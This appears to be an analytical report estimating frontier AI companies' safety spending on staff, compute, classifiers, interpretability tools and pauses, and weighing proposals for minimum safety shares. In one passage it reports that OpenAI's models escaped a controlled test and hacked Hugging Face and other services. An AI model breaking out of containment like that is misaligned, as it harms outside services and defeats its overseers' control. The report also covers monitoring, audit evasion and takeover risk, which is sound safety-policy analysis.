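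Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* may provide better evidence on the two largest safety employers, Anthropic and OpenAI, because it includes a daily archive of their job postings. Researchers could use it to count safety openings each month under one fixed definition. The counts would still measure demand for new staff rather than current headcount, but they would show whether demand was rising.

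### All staff or R&D staff

As with compute, safety's share of staff depends on the total used. Olson divided by all employees, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If half of the 11,000 employees worked in research and development (R&D), including all 373 safety staff, safety's share of R&D staff would be 6.8%. If 100 of the 373 worked outside R&D, in policy or security, the share would be 273 out of 5,500, or 5%. There is no public count of how many of the four companies' staff work in R&D.

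As companies hire more salespeople each year, it matters more whether safety staff are counted as a share of all staff or of R&D staff. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees has 34 safety staff, all in an R&D department of 500. If it then hires 300 salespeople and nobody else, safety falls from 3.4% to 2.6% of all staff but stays at 6.8% of R&D staff. A critic using the share of all staff would accuse the company of neglecting safety when it had only hired salespeople. That share is still somewhat informative, because a company with more customers has more misuse to prevent, so some safety teams ought to grow with sales.

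If Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, and half of all staff do R&D, then safety staff make up 13.6% of R&D staff, four times the published 3.4%. Correcting for bug bounty participants and temporary fellows would lower that share. The count is therefore much better evidence that full-time safety staff are a small minority at these companies than it is for the 3.4% figure.

### What safety staff cost

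Spending on safety staff can be estimated by multiplying headcount by the average cost of an employee. OpenAI's head of preparedness job carried base pay of up to $555,000 a year, according to Tang (2026) in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*. Huxiu reports that most of the insider-threat jobs paid between $200,000 and $500,000, plus shares in at least some cases. A rough assumption is that a safety employee costs between $500,000 and $1 million a year, including shares and overheads.

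| Group | Staff | At $500,000 each | At $1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, Glass.ai's count | 373 | $187 million | $373 million |
| OpenAI, Kolter's figure | 200 | $100 million | $200 million |
| Anthropic, Glass.ai's count | 119 | $60 million | $119 million |

Anthropic spends an estimated 6 to 12 times as much on safety compute as on its 119 safety staff. Applying its July safety share of 6% to the first half of 2026 gives about $356 million of safety compute, or $712 million a year at the same rate.

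Divided among the 119 safety staff Glass.ai counted at Anthropic, the compute estimate comes to about $6 million per person a year. OpenAI's Superalignment team had $5.4 million per person a year, on the most generous reading of what it received. Anthropic's safety researchers may use that much, particularly now that AI agents run many experiments for them, or Glass.ai may have missed a lot of people. With 300 safety staff, the figure would be $2.4 million each, so the compute estimate gives some support to Anthropic's complaint that 119 was too low.

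Staff and compute can be combined into one safety share of R&D cost:

safety share of R&D cost = w × c + (1 − w) × h

Here w is compute's part of R&D cost, c is the safety share of compute and h is the safety share of staff. The formula holds if all R&D cost is either compute or staff, and if safety staff cost as much per head as their colleagues. With w = 0.75, c = 6% and h = 3.4%, the compute term is 4.5% and the staff term is 0.85%, so safety's share of R&D cost is 5.4%.

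The 5.4% combines Anthropic's 6% estimate for a single week, a 3.4% average over four companies and an assumed 0.75, so it does not describe any one company. OpenAI's 2024 figures suggest about 0.64 rather than 0.75, since compute made up about $5 billion of its $7.81 billion R&D spending. Strictly, h should also be a share of R&D staff, which favours the 6.8%.

| Compute's part of R&D cost (w) | Safety share of compute (c) | Safety share of staff (h) | Safety share of R&D cost |
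|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6% | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| 75% | 6% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| 64% | 6% | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| 64% | 6% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| 75% | 2% | 3.4% | 2.4% |

Disputes over staff numbers barely affect the result. When compute makes up three quarters of the cost (w = 0.75), doubling the safety share of staff (h) adds less than one percentage point to the total, while cutting the safety share of compute (c) from 6% to 2% subtracts three points. With w = 0.75 and c = 6%, a company would need 22% of its staff to work on safety to bring the total to 10% through hiring alone. It could also reach 10% by raising c to about 12%.

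Hiring appears to be a cheaper way to expand safety work than adding compute. In the first row of the table, doubling the safety staff costs less than a fifth as much as doubling the safety compute. This assumes that the new staff need no additional compute. That may be true of policy staff, but many alignment researchers need compute for their work, and the Superalignment team complained about a shortage of compute rather than staff.

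## What particular safety measures have cost in compute and delay

To estimate what one more safeguard would require, a developer needs figures for individual measures rather than company-wide shares of staff and compute. Compute figures have been published for a few measures: filtering training data, building interpretability tools and running safeguard classifiers. OpenAI also lost time to its pauses in the summer of 2026, and lost time is harder to price.

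### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology before pretraining makes a model less able to help someone misuse biology. The paper focuses mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can usually undo that training with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

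The filter has two stages. The first is a keyword search, using terms that another language model extracted from 24,453 biology documents. It runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips. About 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of the terms to be flagged and passed without further checks. The second stage is a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, that scores only the flagged documents. The pipeline discards those that score above a threshold.

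The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the operations needed to train the language model, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the whole pipeline used under 1%. The language model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained once on 550 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that training run took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, a fourteenth of what GPT-3's pretraining took.

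The share looks larger in chip time. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours, which would cost $4,300 to $8,600 at $1.50 to $3 an hour. If training ran at 15% to 35% of the chips' peak speed, the range Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, it took about 18,000 to 43,000 chip-hours, and filtering took 7% to 16% as much. On these numbers, the chips ran at about 2% of their peak speed during filtering, perhaps because they were idle during the keyword search. A better-organised run could probably avoid much of that waste, but a developer renting the chips pays for them even when they are idle.

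The filter's share of operations should shrink as models grow. Its cost depends on the amount of text, while the cost of training depends on the amount of text multiplied by the size of the model. The amount of text therefore cancels out:

filter's share of training compute = k ÷ (6 × N)

Here k is the number of filtering operations per token of training text, and N is the number of parameters. A share of 0.83% for a model with 6.9 billion parameters implies a k of about 3.4 × 10^8. With the same filter, the share would be about 0.03% at 175 billion parameters and 8.3% at 690 million. A frontier developer might want a larger classifier or filters for several subjects, which would raise k, but it could reuse the filtered text for later models without filtering it again.

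The 1% covers the compute for applying the filter but not for testing whether it works. To test it, O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on unfiltered data and others on filtered data, each from scratch. Training the unfiltered model and two filtered models takes three full runs, so the experiment used hundreds of times as much compute as the filter. A developer that trusts the published result can skip most of this testing, but one that wants to check the effect on its own model would need to run at least a smaller version of the comparison.

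Filtering also removes useful training text. The researchers' strictest version used the keyword list alone, which needs even less compute but removed 8.4% of pretraining documents, many of them harmless. In the final phase of training, which used more specialised text, keywords alone removed 9.4% of documents and the two-stage filter removed 5%, so the extra compute for the classifier kept more useful text in the training data. To make up the missing tokens, the researchers repeated some of the remaining text.

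The researchers found no loss in abilities unrelated to the filtered subject, though the filtered models may be less useful to biologists who want a model that knows the removed material. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as models with the post-training safeguards the researchers compared. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the prompt or that a search tool retrieved, so they still need other safeguards.

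### Interpretability tools

Interpretability research can take a much larger share of a model's training compute, at least when the model is small. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, from 2024, is a set of sparse autoencoders for studying Gemma 2, the company's family of small open-weight models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks down a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes while processing text. Each number usually mixes many unrelated concepts, so the autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers can then try to work out what each feature represents, such as idioms or references to Paris.

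Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained each autoencoder to minimise

loss = (error in reconstructing the activations)² + λ × (number of active features)

A higher λ gives fewer active features, which are easier to study, but a less accurate reconstruction. No single setting suits every purpose, so the researchers trained several versions for each place in the model. They covered every layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, or more than 2,000 counting the versions with different settings.

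Google DeepMind's announcement of the tools, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts the compute used to make them at about 15% of what it took to train the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Lieberum and colleagues put it at over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. The two figures are compatible. A fifth of GPT-3's compute is about 6.3 × 10^22 operations. If that was 15% of the Gemma model's training compute, the model took about 4.2 × 10^23 operations to train, a third more than GPT-3.

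The true share is lower than 15% because DeepMind's total for the Gemma model excludes some of the compute used to make it. The model learned partly by imitating a larger model's predictions, and the total omits the compute used to generate them. The share also depends on which model is used for comparison. Training the 27-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text would have taken three times as much compute, and Gemma Scope would have come to 5% of that.

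Nearly all the compute went into training the autoencoders rather than running Gemma. A model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, so one pass through 16 billion tokens with the 9-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 × 10^20 operations, less than 0.5% of the total. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the compute needed by saving the activations to disk, about 20 pebibytes in all, and reusing them. Training an average autoencoder took about 3.1 × 10^19 operations. Generating fresh activations for 8 billion tokens would have taken more than four times as many, so doing it separately for each autoencoder would have multiplied the total compute. The researchers calculated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating it once. The 15% figure covers only compute, not disk storage.

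The 15% came to 6.3 × 10^22 operations, which would cost about $75,000 to $350,000 on Denain and Wu's assumptions about utilisation and chip prices. This is only a guide to scale, because DeepMind used its own chips (TPUs). For GPT-4.5, with a midpoint estimate of $390 million for training, 15% would be $58 million. Nobody has shown that the same tools would need the same share of training compute for a model that large.

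DeepMind released a larger set, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports more than 1 trillion trained parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data, five times as much as for the first set. Neither it nor the technical paper, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues' *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), gives a figure for compute, so there is no published share to compare with the 15%.

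If the new tools trained on 8 billion tokens each, as most sizes in the first set did, training their trillion parameters would take roughly 4.8 × 10^22 operations. The same method underestimates the first set's compute, which was at least 6.3 × 10^22 operations, so it probably underestimates the second set's as well. Compute may have grown much less than storage did from the first set to the second.

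Some tools in the new set were harder to build because they analyse several layers at once. With a naive method, doubling the number of layers quadruples the operations. McDougall and colleagues describe software that skips inactive features, so that compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They also started the multi-layer tools from finished single-layer ones, and the tools for the chat versions of Gemma from those for the base versions. They still built the most demanding type, which covers every layer, only for the two smallest models.

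A tool that takes a lot of compute to build isn't necessarily worth it. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, though it still expects the tools to help other researchers. DeepMind only had to train them once, and anyone can now download them for free, but each new family of models needs a new set.

### Safeguard classifiers

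Safeguard classifiers add to the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check what users send to Claude and what Claude sends back. The company writes a list of allowed and disallowed content, uses Claude to generate many examples of each, and trains the classifiers on them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype was expensive to run and refused too many harmless requests, and that an improved version raised compute costs by 23.7% compared with running the model alone.

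The next design used even more compute. It replaced the separate checks with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request, which caught more misuse but added 50% to the compute. Anthropic then put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it, so that the original one examined only suspicious exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this cut the extra compute by a factor of 5.4, which would bring 50% down to about 9%.

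Most of the remaining saving came from reusing computation the main model had already done. While Claude generates text, its activations carry information about whether a request looks harmful, and a small add-on called a linear probe can read that information with very little extra compute. In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a combination of the probe and a larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this adds roughly 1% to the compute used on traffic for the company's Claude Opus 4.0 model.

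The cost of a two-stage system is

added compute = a + p × b

where a is the cost of the first check, b is the cost of the second and p is the share of traffic that goes to the second. With invented values of 0.5% for a, 50% for b and 1% for p, the system adds 1%. If p rises to 10%, it adds 5.5%. A developer whose users ask about biology or chemistry more often could therefore pay more than Anthropic's 1%. So could one with a smaller main model, since a second classifier of the same size would be a larger part of its costs.

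Anthropic had tested related shortcuts in 2025. A standalone classifier added about 25% to the number of operations. The best design that shared computation with the main model added as much compute as one extra layer of that model, which would be about 1% in a model with 100 equal layers, and detected harmful content slightly better than the standalone classifier. The researchers warned that testers had not yet tried to defeat the new design specifically.

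Classifiers also cost money when they refuse legitimate customers, and figures for their share of compute don't include the lost goodwill. The 2025 version raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, a change too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The newer system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5, another of Anthropic's models. Taken at face value, these rates mean 3,800 and 500 wrongly refused requests per million.

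Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. If classifiers had covered all of that traffic, the 2025 version, at 23.7%, would have cost about $560 million, while the newer ones, at about 1%, would have cost about $24 million. The 2025 version would therefore have cost more than safety research, which would have used roughly $356 million over the same period at Anthropic's July share. Anthropic may not run its classifiers on every model, so the actual savings from the newer version are probably smaller than these figures imply.

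OpenAI's Safety Reasoner is a model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether a piece of content breaks it. OpenAI can change the policy without retraining the model, but reasoning takes more compute than a simple classifier does. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced open-weight models built on the same approach, reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of "total compute" in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

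The 16% is the top of a range, and OpenAI doesn't say what total it is a share of. The total is probably the compute used to run the newly launched product, since OpenAI would have little reason to compare a single launch with all of its research and training. The share is also likely to fall after a launch, because OpenAI starts with strict policies and relatively large amounts of compute for safety, then adjusts the policies as it learns what people do with the product.

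OpenAI's 16% and Anthropic's 23.7% are closer than they look because they have different denominators. Anthropic divides the classifiers' compute by the compute used to run the model alone, whereas OpenAI seems to divide by a total that includes the safety reasoning. If a model uses 100 units by itself and classifiers add 23.7, the classifiers make up 23.7 ÷ 123.7, or 19.2%, of the total.

| Safeguard | Added to the unguarded cost | Share of the guarded total |
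|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | 19.2% |
| Single classifier for requests and answers | 50% | 33.3% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | about 1% | about 1% |
| Safety Reasoner at its most expensive | 19.0% | 16% |

The last row assumes that OpenAI's total is the compute for serving the new product. Even if that is correct, the comparison doesn't show which system is better value, because the safeguards cover different content. Anthropic's classifiers mainly target weapons, while OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner for subjects such as self-harm, and for images and video as well as text.

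Much like Anthropic, OpenAI limits the compute it uses by having small classifiers choose what the reasoning model reads. Sometimes the check runs in the background while the user gets an answer, which saves waiting time but not compute. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat its open-weight reasoning models. For a stable, well-understood risk, paying once for labelling may be better than paying for reasoning on every request. The open-weight models are free to download, but users must pay for the chips to run them.

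### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI used the time to improve the isolation of its training systems, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training.

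A second stoppage, of OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run, lasted longer. The run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the two-week pause, although smaller runs and evaluations continued. The company wanted more evidence that its safeguards worked and that the models were aligned before going ahead, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Meanwhile, Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, had shown signs of potentially critical hacking ability. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

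The two-week pause probably wasted much less than two weeks of OpenAI's compute, because the company stopped only some of its training and could use the chips for other work. In the leaked accounts, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under research and development in 2025. At that rate, leaving every chip behind that bill idle for two weeks, or 3.8% of a year, would have wasted about $406 million.

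The lost time may cost more than that. Suppose a new model would earn an extra $300 million a week for 26 weeks, until a rival overtakes it. If the developer releases it two weeks late and the rival's schedule doesn't change, the developer gets 24 weeks of extra earnings and loses $600 million, or 7.7% of the total. It loses this money even if it puts every chip to good use during the pause. The delay can also carry over to later models if researchers would have used the new model to build them.

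Most of this loss depends on what rivals do. If the rival pauses for the same two weeks, the model still leads for 26 weeks, and the developer receives the extra earnings later instead of losing them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI's pause could put it on a different release schedule from Anthropic, which had said it didn't need to slow down, while both companies prepared to go public. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, and its argument depended on what happens when one developer pauses alone.

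How much a company loses by pausing also depends on what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI would probably have had to secure its training systems at some point, so it may have spent part of the two weeks on work it would otherwise have done later. Another break-in could have led to lawsuits, new regulation or a longer stoppage. The pause would have delayed a release by two weeks only if the release was waiting on the paused training. If safety testing or a shortage of chips was already holding up the model, the pause may have added little delay.

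A safety budget would not show the cost of delaying a release or pausing training. It records spending, so it leaves out lost sales. The bill for rented chips stays the same during a pause and still counts as research and development. A pause can also raise safety's share of the compute used, even if the developer does no more safety work. If a developer normally uses 100 units of R&D compute, 6 of them for safety, and a pause idles 20 units of other training, safety's share rises from 6% to 7.5% (6 ÷ 80).

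Monitoring can cause many smaller delays. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, the most serious alerts page its safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a 30-day run stops ten times for two hours each, it loses 20 of its 720 hours, or 2.8%. Monitoring also uses compute, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the inference being monitored. That figure varies substantially with the type of work, according to The Rundown AI. The total also depends on how much is monitored. In August, OpenAI extended monitoring from training and evaluations that involve tools to all use of Astra with tools.

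### Why the percentages can't be added

The published costs grow with different things, so a developer's activities determine which of them matters most.

| Measure | Published cost | Measured against | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filter | under 1% | operations to train a small model | amount of training text |
| Gemma Scope | about 15% | operations to train Gemma 2 9B | number of models and layers studied |
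| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | running the model without them | customer use |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | about 1% | running the model without them | customer use |
| Safety Reasoner | up to 16% | undefined "total compute" | customer use and strictness of policies |
| Two-week pause | 3.8% | one year | number and length of pauses |

The filter and the interpretability tools mainly use compute once per dataset or model, as did InstructGPT's human-feedback training, which took under 2% of pretraining compute. Classifiers keep using compute for as long as people use the model. If pretraining takes 10 units of compute, a filter that adds 1% uses 0.1 units once. A classifier that adds 1% to serving compute uses as much after 10 units of serving, and one that adds 23.7% does so after 0.42 units. For a popular model, a small improvement in the classifier can therefore save more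 compute than filtering uses in total.

Adding the percentages would give a meaningless number because each is a share of a different total. The invented company from earlier spends 100 units a year, including 10 on its final training run and 30 on serving. In this example, pretraining takes 6 of those 10 units, and the company builds interpretability tools for a small model that took 0.5 units to train.

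| Measure | Calculation | Extra units |
|---|---|---|
| Data filter | 1% of 6 | 0.06 |
| Interpretability tools | 15% of 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Classifiers, 2025 version | 23.7% of 30 | 7.11 |
| All three | | 7.2 |

The three percentages add up to 39.7, but the measures total only 7.2 units, and the classifiers account for 98% of that. With the newer classifiers at 1%, the total falls to about 0.4 units. The two-week pause can't be added to this table until someone estimates the lost sales, which depend on the company's rivals as well as its own spending.

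## Proposals for a minimum safety share

Several proposals would require developers to devote a minimum share of their money or compute to safety. Most set the minimum at between a quarter and a third, far above Anthropic's 2026 figure of 6% of research compute, which covers a single week. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute is closer, but only if the pledge is read as generously as possible.

### One third of R&D budgets

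*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) makes the largest request. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI R&D budgets into safety and ethical use. The paper has 25 authors, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

Bengio and colleagues argued that safety research lagged far behind, with an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications. They also argued that developers could not solve the safety problems just by training bigger models with more compute, because more capable systems are better at exploiting weaknesses in human oversight and larger models are harder to interpret. Researchers had done little work on many of these problems, so more R&D might bring progress, though Bengio and colleagues did not know whether it would come in time. Without that progress, a developer would have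 to risk building unsafe systems or fall behind less cautious rivals.

These are good reasons to spend much more than companies did, but they don't show that the share should be one third. Bengio and colleagues describe a third as "comparable to" funding for capabilities, yet if capabilities got the other two thirds, safety would get half as much. Their broad list of safety work includes reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled attacks, so a company could count projects that Anthropic's 6% may leave out.

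The proposed one-third share for safety is a share of spending, so a company could reach it partly by hiring. A third of OpenAI's leaked 2024 R&D spending of $7.81 billion would be $2.6 billion, about five times the estimated cost of that year's final training runs. How much capability research would slow depends on where the money comes from. Suppose a company has an R&D budget of 100 units and spends 6 on safety and 94 on capability. If the budget were fixed, capability spending would have to fall to 66.7 units, a cut of 29%. But the company could also keep capability spending at 94 units and add 41 for safety, bringing its budget to 141 and safety's share to a third.

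### 25% at a set capability score

A newer proposal ties the minimum to what models can do. In a LessWrong forum post titled *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks companies to commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many test results into one number. The share would keep rising after that. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest public model ptd considers, scores 169.

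Both numbers come from a comparison with nuclear power. According to ptd, safety often accounts for at least 20% to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost, and 25% is the midpoint. For the score, ptd compares the $700 billion of damage from the Chernobyl disaster with $3 billion to $6 billion from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. The last step is an assumption that danger doubles with every 5 ECI points. The score at which AI could do as much damage as Chernobyl is then

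score = 169 + 5 × log₂(700 ÷ damage from the hack in billions of dollars)

This gives 203 if the hack did $6 billion of damage and 208 if it did $3 billion.

The doubling rule is the weakest part of this calculation, and ptd calls it heavily simplified. Five points used to correspond to a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by METR, but a model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. The threshold would be 190 to 193 if danger doubled every 3 points, and 238 to 248 if it doubled every 10.

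The 25% figure relies on an analogy with nuclear power, where regulators require equipment such as emergency cooling, and the safety share of capital cost is whatever that equipment costs. The analogy therefore supports making AI developers meet a safety standard, whatever the cost, but it doesn't support a particular level of spending. Nuclear engineers also know much better what to build than alignment researchers, who are still looking for methods that work. Capital cost covers building a plant once, while a share of compute recurs every year.

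ptd doesn't claim that 25% would be enough. An ECI score of 205 is just below 210, the estimated level of AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and ptd admits that asking for only 25% at that point "seems like a bad joke" next to stricter plans. The argument for it is that companies might accept it, and that it would set a precedent.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes the same 25% minimum in *How to pace the US frontier*, one of the stricter plans. American companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and rise once the rules had proved workable. The plan's main purpose is to slow AI development, and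 the safety minimum directs some of the freed compute to safety research.

### Published and audited compute accounts

No minimum can work unless someone can measure the share. Dean and Larsen set out a way to do this on 17 November 2026. A week earlier, Lifland (2026) had argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly all limits on AI research need audited compute accounts, even limits that don't mention compute. For example, a company that promised to delay using a new model for its own research could break that promise on unmonitored chips.

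Dean and Larsen's scheme has four steps:

1. The company logs all its computing work in chip-hours. Each entry records who ran the job, on which type of chip and when, along with details such as the code and data for a research job. Links between entries show which AI agent started a job.
2. The company converts different chips to a common unit and estimates how much capacity is idle. AI systems and people then sort the work into capability and other uses, counting mixed work as capability.
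3. The company publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen research projects that it classed as non-capability.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

Under the proposal, companies would publish the figures in places where false statements carry a penalty. The first would be the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, followed by financial disclosures or direct regulation.

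Their example of such a disclosure uses a hypothetical company. The second column shows the same company after moving compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Example | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the data also used for training | 2% | 1% |
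| Idle | 7% | 7% |

R&D takes 68% of all compute in the first column, so the 4% for other R&D is 5.9% of R&D compute, almost the same as Anthropic's 6%. Counting safeguard classifiers too would bring safety to 8% of all compute. We can also use the example to compare the proposed minimums if we assume that all "other R&D" is safety research and that a third of the budget means a third of R&D compute.

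| Safety research | Share of all compute | Share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and Larsen's example | 4% | 5.9% |
| 25% of R&D compute | 17% | 25% |
| One third of R&D compute | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| 25% of all compute | 25% | 36.8% |
| Dean and Larsen's example after reallocation | 11% | 36.7% |

In this company, a minimum of 25% of all compute would require more safety compute than a minimum of a third of R&D compute. After reallocation, safety research would use only 11% of all compute but more than a third of R&D compute, because the company would do much less R&D.

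Dean and Larsen do not think the basic scheme could verify a slowdown, since companies facing a limit would have strong reasons to evade it. They worry most that companies would get capability work done on outside compute or classify capability research as something else, both of which could happen without anyone explicitly lying. They estimate that stronger auditing could leave an error of about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat.

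An error of that size is tolerable for a cap on capability research but not for a small safety share. If the error is 6% of all compute, a company reporting 20% for capability could be using 26%, still far below the 66% in the original example (64% plus the 2% of customer work also used for training). But the company's entire 4% for other R&D could be misclassified capability work. If the error is instead 6% of the capability figure, it still comes to nearly 4 points in the first column.

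The scheme's main purpose is also to slow AI development. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capability work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. They think this delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up a more durable policy.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

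A developer with a fixed stock of chips can expand safety research only by taking compute from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two main sources, customers and capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models one AI lab during a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top experts. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and the lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

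The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The risk at any moment is

hazard = (risk from time at the current capability level + risk from further progress) × e^(−S)

where S is the lab's stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later risk. If H is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% probability means an H of about 1.39.

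More safety compute speeds up learning, with diminishing returns:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Half of the lab's learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from studying the models the lab already runs. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about 21%.

If a lab takes compute for safety work from its customers, they get worse service during the takeoff period, but this doesn't slow progress. Taking the compute from capability research does slow progress, which gives the lab more time to learn before it reaches each dangerous level but also keeps it at that level for longer. Customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free once capability research is finished.

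Which source reduces customer services less depends mainly on whether customers could use that freed compute. If they could, their share would jump from 45% to 95% at the end of the period, and they would lose a month of much better service for every month of delay. If they couldn't, perhaps because the chips suited training better than serving, they would lose much less from delay. Gan calculates the effect of moving a little more compute into safety when the lab already gives safety 14.8% and customers 35.2%, and measures the losses in units of an index of customer services.

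| Source of the extra safety compute | Cost to customers | Reduction in H | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 39.3 | 3.29 | 0.084 |
| Research, if customers can use the freed compute | 66.1 | 4.10 | 0.062 |
| Research, if they can't | 37.1 | 4.10 | 0.111 |

Taking the compute from research removes 25% more hazard than taking it from customers in both cases, but it is the better trade-off only in the second. The two options break even when customers would get 63.5% of compute after the takeoff period. Above that share, taking the compute from customers is the better trade-off.

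In the main results, customers can lose no more than 11.5% of the value of their services during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. A constant safety share of 14.8%, taken entirely from customers, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. A plan that takes the same value from customers but does most of the safety work early lowers it to 51%. Under that plan, the safety share starts at more than a third of compute and falls to 5% by the halfway point in capability. If the starting probability is 25%, the early plan lowers it to 14%. Also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the 51% by less than one percentage point.

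Safety work does better when done early because the knowledge it produces reduces all later risk, and because customers lose less while models are weaker and compute is scarcer. This is a reason not to wait until models reach an ECI score of 205, but it assumes that safety research is as productive with early models as with later ones. If its productivity rose more than about threefold over the period, starting later could be better.

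The drop from 75% to 51% follows from assumptions rather than measurements. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, which had offered them "for the sake of example". The same group thought that strict safety rules could reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan assumed that a 12-month pause would do this and set the productivity of safety research to match, so the model is built on the premise that safety research works well. Gan also assumed that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In a variant where the danger continues, a constant safety share funded by customers leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

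Whether safety compute should come from customers or research is also sensitive to the figures used. When capability research takes more than 64% of compute, research is the better source, even if customers could use all the compute freed by cutting it, because a small cut then causes little delay. Gan applies this threshold to Anthropic, where at least 73% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, and concludes that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. But the 73% includes free users and safety research. Subtracting Tom's Hardware's highest estimate for free access leaves 66%, and subtracting 6% of that for safety leaves 62%, just below the threshold. Internal use outside research would lower the share further.

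The answer also depends on how quickly extra service loses value for customers. Gan assumes that value grows with the square root of service. If it levelled off much faster, drawing on research would sacrifice less value than drawing on customers in both cases in the table. The reverse would be true if it levelled off more slowly. Gan treats this assumption as a choice about how to value services, not as an estimate.

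### Relabelling

A company can meet a quota by doing more safety research or by relabelling existing research as safety. The hypothetical developer's safety share rose from 6% to 16% when it counted mixed work as safety. It could reach 25% by relabelling another 9 of its 100 units.

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have great difficulty detecting capability research done with safety compute, because companies know far more about their own research and most of it probably serves both purposes. Instead of having regulators classify the research, it proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of work done with the safety compute, apart from approved exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals. However, companies might keep their most advanced code out of safety experiments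 to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant to their newest models.

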